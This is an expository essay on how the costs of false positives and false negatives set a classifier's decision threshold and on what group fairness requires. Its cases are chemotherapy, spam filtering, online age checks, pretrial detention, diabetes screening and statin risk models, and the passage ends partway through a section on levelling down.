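# Who bears the cost of a classifier's errors, and what fairness then requires

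## Classification errors, their costs and the decision threshold

A classifier sorts cases by whether they probably have some condition, such as whether a patient has cancer or a post is spam. It may flag a case that lacks the condition (a false positive) or miss one that has it (a false negative), and what fairness requires depends partly on whom each error harms. A patient considering chemotherapy bears both risks herself, since she may go through a harsh treatment for a cancer she does not have, or leave a real cancer untreated. With a social media spam filter, the two errors affect different people. Removing a legitimate post mainly harms the person who published it, while letting spam through affects the people reading their feeds. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) draws this contrast in describing how a team at Facebook checked the company's own systems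 for fairness. Its argument rests on a short calculation using costs and probabilities.

### Counting the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, a number that rises with the likelihood of the condition. The system treats, screens or removes when the score is at or above a decision threshold, and otherwise does nothing. Once the truth is known, each case falls into one of four categories, according to whether the system acted and whether the condition was present. The table shows these categories for an invented group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease.

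| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Lacks the condition | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition, here 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the condition whom the classifier flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the condition whom it misses, 20 out of 100, or 20%.

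A doctor with a positive result usually wants a different number, the share of flagged people who are ill. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. The two kinds of ratio are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of all flags that are wrong, which would give 53% on these numbers instead of 10%. The standard definition, which Chouldechova (2017) also uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, is the share of people without the condition who are flagged.

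A score is calibrated if, among cases given a score of p, a proportion p have the condition. For example, 30% of patients scored at 0.3 turn out to be ill. Many models' scores are not calibrated, and some fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Bakalar and colleagues therefore distinguish the decision threshold from the implied threshold, which is the actual probability of the condition among cases scoring exactly at the decision threshold. The two are equal when the score is calibrated, but a system with an uncalibrated score that removes posts scoring 0.9 or more might be removing posts that have a 70% chance of being spam.

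### From the cost ratio to the threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers (false negatives) but more needless chemotherapy (false positives). To choose a threshold, someone has to decide how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive. The cost ratio c expresses that judgment as the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive.

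Take a single case that has the condition with probability p, and set the cost of a false positive at 1, so that a false negative costs c. Acting is a mistake only if the condition is absent, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Holding back is a mistake only if the condition is present, so its expected cost is p × c. Acting is the cheaper choice when

pc > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + c).

In the chemotherapy example of Bakalar and colleagues, the doctor judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, so c = 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Among 100 patients who each have exactly a 20% chance of cancer, treating everyone produces 80 false positives with a harm of 1 each, and treating no one produces 20 false negatives with a harm of 4 each. The total harm is 80 either way, so the doctor should be indifferent at 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, c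 = 1 and the threshold is 50%. For the spam filter, Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, so c = 0.1 and the threshold is 91%. Out of eleven posts at that level, ten are spam and one is legitimate, and removing the legitimate post does as much harm as leaving up the ten spam posts.

The 20% figure illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor guide to oncology. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023), clinicians want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, and would order a scan or a biopsy first anyway. The paper contrasts this with malaria, which is lethal and fast enough that doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable.

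Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit the medical form of this rule to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it almost fifty years earlier. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended it to the choice between withholding treatment, testing further and treating straight away. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the equivalent rule for machine learning and concluded from it that it can be right to act as if a condition is present when it is probably absent, which people tend to find odd. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

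Each of the two costs in c is the extra cost of taking the wrong action rather than the right one for a person in that condition. In Elkan's example of a bank loan, turning an applicant away produces the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the cost of a wrongful refusal is the profit the bank gave up. If that profit is 1 and the principal lost in a default is 5, then c = 5 and the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds one in six. Benefits need no separate entry, because a forgone benefit already counts as a cost. The costs don't have to be in money.

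The costs have to come from somebody's judgement, though, and judgements vary. Jacobs and colleagues had groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience list the harms of each error and divide 100 points among those harms. The share of points given to false positives is the threshold, since 1/(1 + c) is the false positive's share of the combined cost. On when to move an HIV patient to second-line drugs in a poor setting, one group arrived at 24%, which corresponds to a c of about 3. Another group, given the same scenario, first said 46%, then 42% on a second weighing. Patients also differ in how heavily they weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for this to the medical formula, so the threshold changes with the patient's weighting.

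A developer who leaves c unstated and picks the threshold that gives the most correct answers has in effect chosen c = 1. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, used in more than half of the papers that evaluated a yes/no classifier. They point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats a wrongful imprisonment as equally bad as a wrongful release.

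### Where the base rate goes

Neither the group's base rate nor the way risk is distributed within it appears in 1/(1 + c). Bakalar and colleagues derive the same formula for a whole population, and the derivation makes clear why. The total cost at a threshold t is the number of false positives plus c times the number of false negatives. Raise t by a sliver, and the system stops acting on the few cases that sat right at the threshold. Those that lacked the condition are now false positives avoided, each saving 1; those that had it are new false negatives, each costing c. Total cost is at its lowest where the savings and the losses balance. How many cases sit at the threshold multiplies both sides of that balance and cancels out, so only the proportion with the condition matters, and at the best threshold that proportion is 1/(1 + c). (The argument needs the probability of the condition to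 rise with the score, as it does for any sensible one.)

The base rate still matters a great deal because it affects p, the probability of disease that the doctor compares with the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the result. Suppose a positive result multiplies the odds by nine. For a patient from a group in which 10% have the disease, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. For a patient from a group in which 1% have it, the probability rises to about 8%. With c = 4, the threshold is 20%, so the doctor treats the first patient but not the second, even though their test results are the same.

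All this assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, then admitting one patient excludes another, and the cut-off depends on how many sicker people are waiting. Flores and colleagues treat such quota problems separately for this reason.

### Fairness measures that compare groups

Much of the research on fair classification starts by comparing a system's statistics across demographic groups, such as women and men. It often uses three measures. *Error-rate parity* requires equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both. *Equal decision rates*, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the system to flag the same share of each group. *Calibration across groups* requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the condition in every group.

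The choice between them became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups, and other researchers confirmed that the scores were calibrated.

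They could both be right because the base rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data that Chouldechova analysed. The invented disease group shows the mechanism. Put beside it a second group of 1,000 in which 200 people are ill, and give the classifier the same error rates there: a 20% false negative rate and a 10% false positive rate. It now flags 160 people who are ill and 80 who are not, so a flag is correct 67% of the time, against 47% in the first group. The error rates match and the meaning of a flag does not. Chouldechova proved the general relation for yes/no classifiers. With b for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

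FPR = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups share a positive predictive value but differ in b, they cannot also share both error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. Instead of equal error rates, they require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the condition and the same average score among people who lack it. A score can meet both requirements and be calibrated within each group only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even a score that nearly meets all three requirements must be nearly perfect or describe groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

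A more recent result turns this all-or-nothing statement into an equation. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and show that

miscalibration between groups + error imbalance between groups = mean-squared error × difference in group share.

Both terms on the left are weighted sums. Mean-squared error is the average squared gap between the score and the truth (1 or 0), and the last term is one group's share of the people who have the condition minus its share of the people who do not. The 2016 theorem follows, because if both terms on the left are zero, either the mean-squared error is zero or the base rates are equal. In the two-group disease example, the right-hand side is about 0.015, and because the error rates match, the miscalibration term accounts for all of it. A developer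 who adjusts a model without making it more accurate can only move the total from one term to the other. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness adjustments to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. Their terms can be positive or negative, so disparities in opposite directions can cancel in the sum. Elzayn and Goldin state explicitly that the identity does not determine which allocation is ethically right.

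A designer can partly reconcile calibration with equal error rates by imposing them at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin cite 2020 work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a score can stay calibrated in each group while the yes/no decisions based on it have equal error rates. However, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a study of pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that the rule with the greatest net benefit holds everyone to one risk threshold. The best rule that also equalises detention rates or false positive rates generally gives up some of that benefit and needs a separate threshold for each group, for instance detaining white defendants at a 10% risk of violent crime and black defendants at 20%.

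That proof assumes that an error has the same cost for everyone, but the cost may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that setting bail too high can do more harm to people who are already disadvantaged. If so, c differs between the groups, and the threshold should too. Choosing c also involves an assumption about whose costs to compare. For the chemotherapy patient, c compares two possible outcomes for her. For the defendant awaiting trial, it compares his detention with violence that other people would suffer, and for the spam filter, it compares publishers' losses with consumers' annoyance. The formula gives a threshold in all three cases but doesn't specify whose costs c compares.

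## Who can bear the cost of an error

The two costs in c can fall on people in four ways. The table gives an example of each.

| Arrangement | Example | A false positive harms | A false negative harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person risks both errors | Chemotherapy | The patient, who goes through treatment without having cancer | The patient, whose cancer goes untreated |
| Different people in one demographic group bear them | Detention before trial, where any victim would come from the defendant's own community | The defendant, who would have hurt no one | The person he attacks |
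| People in different roles bear them | A spam filter | The publisher of a legitimate post | The consumer who sees spam |
| The decision-maker bears some of the cost | A bank loan | The applicant, who would have repaid, and the bank, which forgoes the profit | The bank, which loses its money, and the borrower, who defaults |

The arrangements can overlap. The defendant and the person he might attack share a community, but they are also in different roles.

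In Elkan's loan example, c reflected only the bank's costs, a lost profit of 1 and a lost principal of 5, and the threshold was about 17%. Suppose that a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 1, and that a default costs the borrower 1 in penalties and damaged credit. A false positive then costs 2 in total and a false negative 6, so c falls from 5 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%. Applicants with a risk between 17% and 25% would get a loan if the bank counted their costs as well as its own. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, accept that a bank's best threshold may differ from society's. They add that a threshold is still the right kind of rule once someone has decided how to trade off the bank's interests against society's.

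The law can change how much of the cost reaches the decision-maker. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that marginalised groups currently bear the costs of poor risk assessment, because the tools disproportionately misjudge their members as high-risk. It proposes using liability to shift those costs to the companies that provide the models, or in some circumstances to the decision-makers, who would then have a reason to invest in better predictions. But liability only moves money, so it cannot give back the time a needlessly detained defendant spent in jail.

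### Risking an error and suffering one

Bakalar and colleagues write that in cancer treatment both potential costs fall on the same patient. The costs are only potential because a patient risks both errors before anyone knows whether she is ill, but can suffer only one of them from a single decision. Needless chemotherapy can only happen to someone without cancer, and a missed cancer can only happen to someone with it.

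Bakalar and colleagues use an example of 34 women at four levels of risk, nine of whom have cancer. With c = 4, the doctor treats the 18 women at the two highest levels, where the chance of cancer is 25% or 50%. Eleven of those 18 do not have cancer, and two of the 16 untreated women do. In hindsight, the eleven who were over-treated and the two who were missed are different women. Someone who looked only at the results could describe the policy as putting eleven women through chemotherapy for nothing so that seven others could get the treatment they needed.

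That description leaves out the risk each person faced before the outcome was known. Take the eight women at the 25% level, two of whom have cancer. If the doctor treats them, each has a 75% chance of going through chemotherapy needlessly, an expected cost of 0.75. If the doctor doesn't, each has a 25% chance of an untreated cancer, which is four times as bad, so the expected cost is 1. If they all weigh the harms at four to one and know nothing more about their own risk, all eight would choose treatment out of self-interest alone, including the six who don't have cancer. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) makes the same point about screening for diabetes. If people agree on the costs and one person's screening doesn't affect anyone else, the rule that is best for each person is also best for the population.

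### What the person knows

A case is therefore a same-person case if, given what a person knows before the system decides, either error could happen to her and harm her.

A little algebra shows why her knowledge matters. Suppose she thinks she has the condition with probability q, and the system has a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR. With the cost of a false positive set at 1, the errors she can expect from the system cost her

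(1 − q) × FPR + q × c × FNR.

If q is between 0 and 1, she has a stake in both error rates. If q is 0, the second term is 0 however large c is, and the best system for her never flags anybody. With c = 4 and the error rates of the invented disease example (10% for false positives, 20% for false negatives), a patient who puts her own risk at 10% has an expected cost of 0.09 from needless treatment and 0.08 from a missed disease. A patient who knew she was healthy would have an expected cost of 0.10, all of it from needless treatment. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues observe that someone certain of not having diabetes would rather skip the screening, since the blood test would take time and cause discomfort without benefiting her.

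Only one of the two errors is possible for an honest publisher's own post. She knows the post isn't spam, so the only error she has to fear is its removal. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that the best filter for publishers would classify almost nothing as spam. They concede that a scrupulous publisher might want some filtering so that spam doesn't drown out her work, but she would still want a more lenient filter than consumers do. Besides, her interest in that filtering concerns what happens to other people's posts.

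To pass the test, a person must be harmed by the error as well as uncertain about the condition. Someone who posts a cruel joke may not know whether it breaks a platform's rule against bullying. The platform could err in either direction, but wrongly leaving the joke up harms the person it is about, not the person who posted it. A spammer knows that his post is spam and hopes for a false negative.

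Consumers don't fit the usual contrast neatly. A consumer doesn't know whether the next post in the queue is spam, and an error harms her either way, since even a wrongful removal deprives her of a post she might have liked. She only just passes the test, because most of that loss falls on the publisher. Most of the conflict over the filter comes from publishers, who already know whether their own posts are spam.

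The errors a patient risks also depend on timing. When the doctor chooses the threshold, she risks both being treated unnecessarily and being a missed case. Once she learns that her score is below the threshold, she knows the doctor won't treat her, so the only error she still risks is being a missed case.

### Age checks

Age checks on websites are a clear different-stakeholder case because most people know their own age. Australia has ordered social media sites to block users under 16, and 19 American states had restricted the display of obscene material to minors by late 2024. One cheap way to comply is to have software estimate a visitor's age from a photograph. If the software is treated as a test for being under the age limit, a false positive blocks an adult and a false negative admits a minor. McIlroy-Young (2025) writes in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* that false positives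 mainly harm users, while false negatives mainly harm the website's operator and, in theory, society.

The test gives the same division. An adult knows she is an adult, so the check cannot wrongly let her through to pornography. The only error she risks is being turned away, because the software misjudges her face or because her photo is too dark or blurred for a confident estimate. A minor knows he is a minor, so he can only be wrongly let through. The laws presume that this would harm him, and he may disagree, but either way no user risks both errors. Some minors will try to get through by fooling the check. McIlroy-Young describes software that feeds synthetic video to the site in place of a webcam picture, and cruder tricks with printed images and masks. A patient who doesn't know whether she has cancer has no comparable reason to fool a cancer test.

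(The labels are treacherous here. According to Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a 2026 blog post, people in this field mostly call it a "positive" when the system *accepts* a user. McIlroy-Young defines a false positive as a user wrongly judged too young, but then lists spoofing, which lets minors in, as a cause of false positives.)

Age estimates are typically off by a year or more, so sites build in a margin. A site that must keep out under-18s commonly asks for further proof from anyone who looks younger than 25, according to a 2026 briefing from UK Parliament POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. Educated Guesswork points out that a site that instead rejects everyone who looks under 25 will reject most adults under 25. Margins of two to five years are more common, and they still exclude many people between 18 and 25. Older adults are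 rarely rejected. Yoti, a company that sells age estimation, reports that a cut-off of 20 wrongly rejects 0.12% of 30-year-olds. Checking identity documents instead shifts the burden to people of any age who don't have them, and about 9% of American adults lack a valid driving licence. The method of checking therefore affects which adults are wrongly turned away.

The operator also has a stake. In the United Kingdom, platforms that host pornography or certain other harmful content and fail to check ages face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. New York has proposed caps on the share of minors a site may admit, ranging from 0.1% of children up to the age of seven to 15% of 17-year-olds. To meet such caps with a given piece of software, a site must adjust its threshold and accept whatever share of adults it then turns away. Penalties make admitting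 a minor more expensive for the operator, so it works with a higher c and blocks more adults.

Errors by the same software can harm different people depending on where it is used. The British government plans to test facial age estimation on unaccompanied asylum seekers, whose care depends on whether officials consider them children. On an age-restricted website, an estimate that is too high admits a minor. In an asylum case, it can lead officials to deny a child the protections that children receive. An estimate that is too low would keep an adult off the website, but in an asylum case it could lead officials to house an adult with children, who would bear the risk. Officials already get these decisions wrong without the software. UK Parliament POST reports that 17% of the people they initially judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children.

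### Polar and non-polar decisions

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, make a related distinction for medicine. They call a prediction *non-polar* when the patient and the clinician both want it to be accurate, as when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin. A prediction is *polar* when the person it describes prefers one end of the scale, whatever the truth is. For example, a defendant wants a low reoffending score and a loan applicant wants a high credit rating. Medicine has polar predictions too. Patients want to rank high when a hospital rations something scarce, such as donor organs, and low when a prediction could lead to coercion, such as quarantine.

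Paulus and Kent argue that questions of fairness arise only for polar predictions, because justice is about settling conflicting claims, and a patient and doctor who both want the truth have none to settle. Errors in a non-polar prediction can still harm one group more than another, which they call bias and treat separately. For example, wealthy communities get more screening for thyroid and breast cancer and therefore more diagnoses, so a model trained on diagnoses could direct still more screening to people who already have plenty. Because of this distinction, Paulus and Kent would include race in a model used to help patients choose treatment, if it improved the predictions, but not in one used to decide who gets a loan, even if it made lending more efficient.

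Polarity often matches the division between same-person and different-stakeholder cases. Chemotherapy is a non-polar, same-person case, while spam filters and age checks are polar and have different stakeholders. This is because someone who would suffer from either mistake, and doesn't know whether she has the condition, wants the truth, while someone who would suffer from only one mistake wants whichever answer avoids it.

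Paulus and Kent classify uses of a prediction, whereas the test applies to a person, so the two sometimes give different results. The person who is certain she does not have diabetes wants a low risk score, so the prediction is polar for her even though it is non-polar for nearly everyone else at the clinic. A prediction can also have both kinds of use. Paulus and Kent mention an estimate of kidney function that doctors use both to prioritise patients for transplants, where patients want a particular result, and to set drug doses, where they want the right one.

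Lending is a harder case. Paulus and Kent treat it as polar, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a borrower who defaults is also harmed, through fees, penalties and worse credit later on. Bakalar and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that, in some lending situations, equalising false negative rates by race would predictably lower the credit scores of certain African American borrowers. An applicant who is unsure whether she can repay therefore has some reason to want an accurate prediction, even if it leads to a refusal. She is in a similar position to the chemotherapy patient. An applicant who is certain she will repay is more like the honest publisher, though the same bank assesses both applicants with the same score.

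Polarity is also incomplete for different-stakeholder cases, because it describes what the person under assessment wants but not who is harmed if she gets it wrongly. Spam that gets through a filter mainly harms the consumer, and a wrongly released defendant harms whoever he attacks.

### Costs that stay within a community

The people harmed by an error may live close to the person the system assesses. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that costs and benefits are sometimes "largely internalized within communities". In most violent crimes the victim knows the offender, and there is evidence that most occur within racial groups, so detaining a dangerous defendant mainly protects his own community. They make a similar argument about loans. The borrower gets the money and bears much of the cost of a default, and if a foreclosure lowers the value of nearby houses, most of those houses also belong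 to the borrower's community.

If that is right, and if the costs are about the same for everyone, the best threshold for society as a whole is also the best for each community. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this to argue against error-rate parity. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they suppose that the best threshold for detention is a 25% risk of violent crime. The least costly way to equalise false positive rates would then need a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. They argue that the first would be too strict and that the second would be too lenient, which would harm black communities, so both communities would do worse than under a single threshold.

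A community's cost here is the total across its members, which can fall even when some of them lose badly. At a 25% threshold, c is 3. Suppose that 100 defendants from one community each have a 40% chance of committing a violent crime, and that every potential victim lives there too. Detaining them all produces 60 false positives, at a cost of 60, while releasing them all produces 40 false negatives, at a cost of 120. Detaining everyone therefore leaves the community better off by 60, and no other community bears any of the cost. But the 60 defendants who would have hurt nobody are jailed, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours whom the other 40 would have attacked.

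Each of the eight women at the 25% risk level would have chosen chemotherapy for herself, because it guarded against a danger to her. A defendant thinking only of himself would be unlikely to choose detention, because the main danger is to someone else. The arithmetic cannot determine whether his neighbours' gain makes up for his loss.

Whether costs stay inside a group also depends on how one defines the group. If the defendants are mostly men and many of the people they would attack are women, costs that stay within a neighbourhood or racial group still pass from men to women.

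### Roles and demographic groups

A person's role, such as publisher or consumer, determines which error they mainly bear. A demographic group usually contains people in every role, and the same woman may publish a post in the morning and read other people's posts in the afternoon. Over a year on the platform she risks both errors, although a decision about one of her own posts exposes her to only one of them.

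Bakalar and colleagues keep the two ideas apart in their notation. For posts by publishers in group *a* that consumers in group *b* may see, the total cost is

cost(a, b) = FP(a, b) + c(a, b) × FN(a, b),

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among those posts. The letters *a* and *b* stand for demographic groups. The roles are built into the two terms, because the false positives always count against the publishers in *a* and the false negatives against the consumers in *b*. With women and men as the groups, there are four combinations, including women's posts that other women see, and every one of them contains the same conflict between publisher and consumer.

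No such conflict exists between publishers in different groups. As Bakalar and colleagues note, a platform can be more lenient towards one group's posts without being harsher towards another's. So a comparison can show that groups are treated equally without addressing the question of roles. For example, a filter that wrongly removes 30% of women's legitimate posts and 30% of men's treats the sexes alike but is terrible for publishers.

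Among people in the same role, the cost of errors can still fall more heavily on some demographic groups. The false positives of an age check fall on adults, but McIlroy-Young expects the software to misjudge minorities and poorer users more often, the latter because they are less able to fix bad cameras and lighting. Tests on visa photographs have also found consistently higher error rates for female faces.

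## When one patient faces both kinds of error

A cancer clinic has no conflict like the one between publishers and consumers, but it still has to decide how to treat different demographic groups. Bakalar and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, the doctor should use the same risk threshold for treating every patient, even if error rates then differ widely between groups.

### The argument for one threshold

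The argument rests on five premises:

1. Each patient risks both errors.
2. The cost ratio c is the same in every group.
3. The scores are calibrated within each group.
4. Treating one patient takes nothing from another.
5. Fairness does not require harming one group when no other group gains.

Because each patient risks both errors, the threshold with the lowest expected cost, 1/(1 + c), is also the one she would choose for herself. If c is the same for everyone, that threshold is too, and if the scores are calibrated, it corresponds to the same score in every group. Because treating one patient takes nothing from another, moving the threshold for women doesn't affect men. Moving any group off the shared threshold therefore makes that group worse off and no group better off, which the last premise rules out.

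Only that last premise is a principle of fairness. The others describe the disease, the patients, the data and the clinic, and any of them may be false in a particular hospital. For example, when treatment places are short, treating one patient takes a place from another. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) notes that a clinic then can't always use the clinically best threshold.

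### Chemotherapy for women and men

Bakalar and colleagues compare the 34 women in their chemotherapy example with 32 men. The cancer is slightly less common among the men (22% versus 26%), and more of the men are at low risk.

| Chance of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Decision when c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| 17% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
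| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |
| All | 34 (9) | 32 (7) | |

With a threshold of 20%, the doctor needlessly treats eleven women and six men, and misses cancer in two women and three men. If each missed cancer counts as four needless treatments, the total harm is 11 + 4 × 2 = 19 for the women and 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 for the men. The false negative rate is 2/9, or 22%, for the women and 3/7, or 43%, for the men.

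Women have a higher false positive rate than men, at 44% compared with 24%, and the average cost per patient is almost identical, at 0.56 for each sex. The difference in false negative rates alone therefore doesn't show that the doctor neglects men. The men's false negative rate is high because three of their seven cancers are in low-risk men, whom the doctor cannot tell apart from the 19 healthy men at the same risk levels.

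Suppose the doctor tries to close the gap by withholding treatment from the eight women at 25% risk. The women's false negative rate rises to 4/9, or 44%, close to the men's. Six women avoid needless chemotherapy, but two more cancers go untreated. The women's total cost rises from 19 to 21, while the men's stays at 18.

The doctor could instead treat nine more men, chosen at random from the twelve at 17% risk. On average, this would lower the men's false negative rate to 21%, about the same as the women's. It would also put seven or eight more healthy men through chemotherapy, and the men's total cost would rise from 18 to 19.5 while the women's stayed at 19. Either change makes one sex worse off without helping the other.

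### Screening for diabetes

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, make the same argument with real data. They studied about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who took part in an American health survey between 2011 and 2018, which combined interviews with laboratory tests. About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes, and people who learn of it early can manage it better. Testing costs money and perhaps some lost pay. Citing earlier medical research, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take screening to be worthwhile for a typical patient whose risk exceeds 1.5%. That threshold implies a c of about 66, meaning that missing a case is about 66 times as bad as testing someone needlessly.

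The risk estimates use each person's age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. At the 1.5% threshold, a clinic would screen 76% of white patients, 88% of black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. It would miss 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do.

The clinic could make those two false negative rates equal, at 0.7%, by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then take a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test that is worthwhile for them. Screening an equal share of each group has much the same effect, since it requires thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

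The loss to each of these people is small. Under the weights implied by the 1.5% threshold, an Asian patient with a 2% risk who misses out on screening loses the equivalent of about a third of the harm from one needless test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk who gets screened loses about a fifth. A wrong decision does little harm to anyone near the threshold, so a modest shift in the threshold does little harm too. But that harm has no offsetting benefit, because neither group gains from the other's loss.

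Leaving race out of the model causes a different kind of error. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15%, but the true rate among such patients is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimates 1.9%, but the true rate is 1.3%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one they'd be better off without. Both groups face the same 1.5% threshold, but because the scores are miscalibrated, it corresponds to a different true risk in each group.

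The study calculates whom a clinic would screen but doesn't follow patients afterwards, so how much anyone gains depends on whether 1.5% is the right threshold. The reasoning for comparing the policies works for any threshold that suits all the groups.

### Net benefit and fairness in training

Medical statisticians often express the value of a threshold as *net benefit*, which counts the cases a system catches and subtracts a penalty for needless treatment:

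net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)] / number of people assessed.

Here t is the probability threshold that best reflects the two costs. Since t = 1/(1 + c), the weight t/(1 − t) equals 1/c. With c = 4, four needless treatments cancel out one cancer caught. The doctor in the chemotherapy example catches seven cancers among the 34 women and treats eleven women needlessly, so the net benefit is (7 − 11/4)/34 = 0.125. That is as good as catching 12.5 cancers per 100 women with no needless treatment. Withholding treatment from the eight women at 25% risk would lower the net benefit to 0.110.

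The men's net benefit is only 0.078, almost entirely because fewer of them have cancer. Net benefit therefore works well for comparing two policies for the same group, but poorly for judging whether two groups are equally well served.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure to test whether building fairness into a model's training helps any group of patients. The researchers took the insurance records of about 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 and trained models to predict each person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The researchers assessed the models at risk levels of 7.5% and 20%, which American guidelines treat as important.

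Pfohl and colleagues estimated that a statin reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke by 27.5% of its starting value. For a patient with a 7.5% risk, that is a reduction of about two percentage points. A doctor who starts prescribing at 7.5% therefore judges the drug's harms to be about as bad as a two-point risk of a heart attack or stroke.

The researchers compared an ordinary model, trained on everyone together, with separate models for each group, models penalized in training for performing unequally across groups, and models trained to focus on the group they served worst. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, none of the alternatives gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model did.

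They also tested a penalty for unequal error rates. The ordinary model's true and false positive rates were highest among black patients, 13.6% of whom had one of these events within ten years, and lowest among Asian patients, 8.3% of whom did. Strengthening the penalty pushed the differences in error rates towards zero. But the strongest penalties did this by moving everyone's predicted risk towards the average, which understated the danger to high-risk patients and overstated it for low-risk patients. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. The researchers could recover most of the loss by adjusting the thresholds, but the error rates then differed about as much as under the ordinary model, or more.

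Mild penalties did little or no harm, and at the 20% level they may have helped slightly. The ordinary model had overestimated risk in every group, and a mild penalty happened to improve its calibration. So developers can't assume that ordinary training produces calibrated scores.

The study has weaknesses. About four fifths of the patients died, started a statin or left their insurance plan before ten years had passed, so the researchers gave the remaining patients extra weight to compensate. They also calculated the benefit of treatment from an assumed effect of statins, and assumed that the records were equally accurate for every group. The earlier *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) advised hospitals to audit models with fairness measures only if they could relate those measures to the effects of the treatment. Gorgels, Barreñada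 and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, proposed training a model to maximise a smoothed version of net benefit at the threshold doctors will use.

### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means making groups more equal by worsening one group's outcome without improving another's. Withholding chemotherapy from the eight women is an example. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods tend to do this by default. Requiring equal false negative rates doesn't set the rate, so missing 50% of cases in both groups meets the requirement just as missing 5% does. Developers usually pick whichever qualifying model gives the most correct answers. The way to close the gap that loses the fewest correct answers is then to change the model's least certain decisions, flagging more of the uncertain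 cases in the group with the higher false negative rate and fewer in the other.

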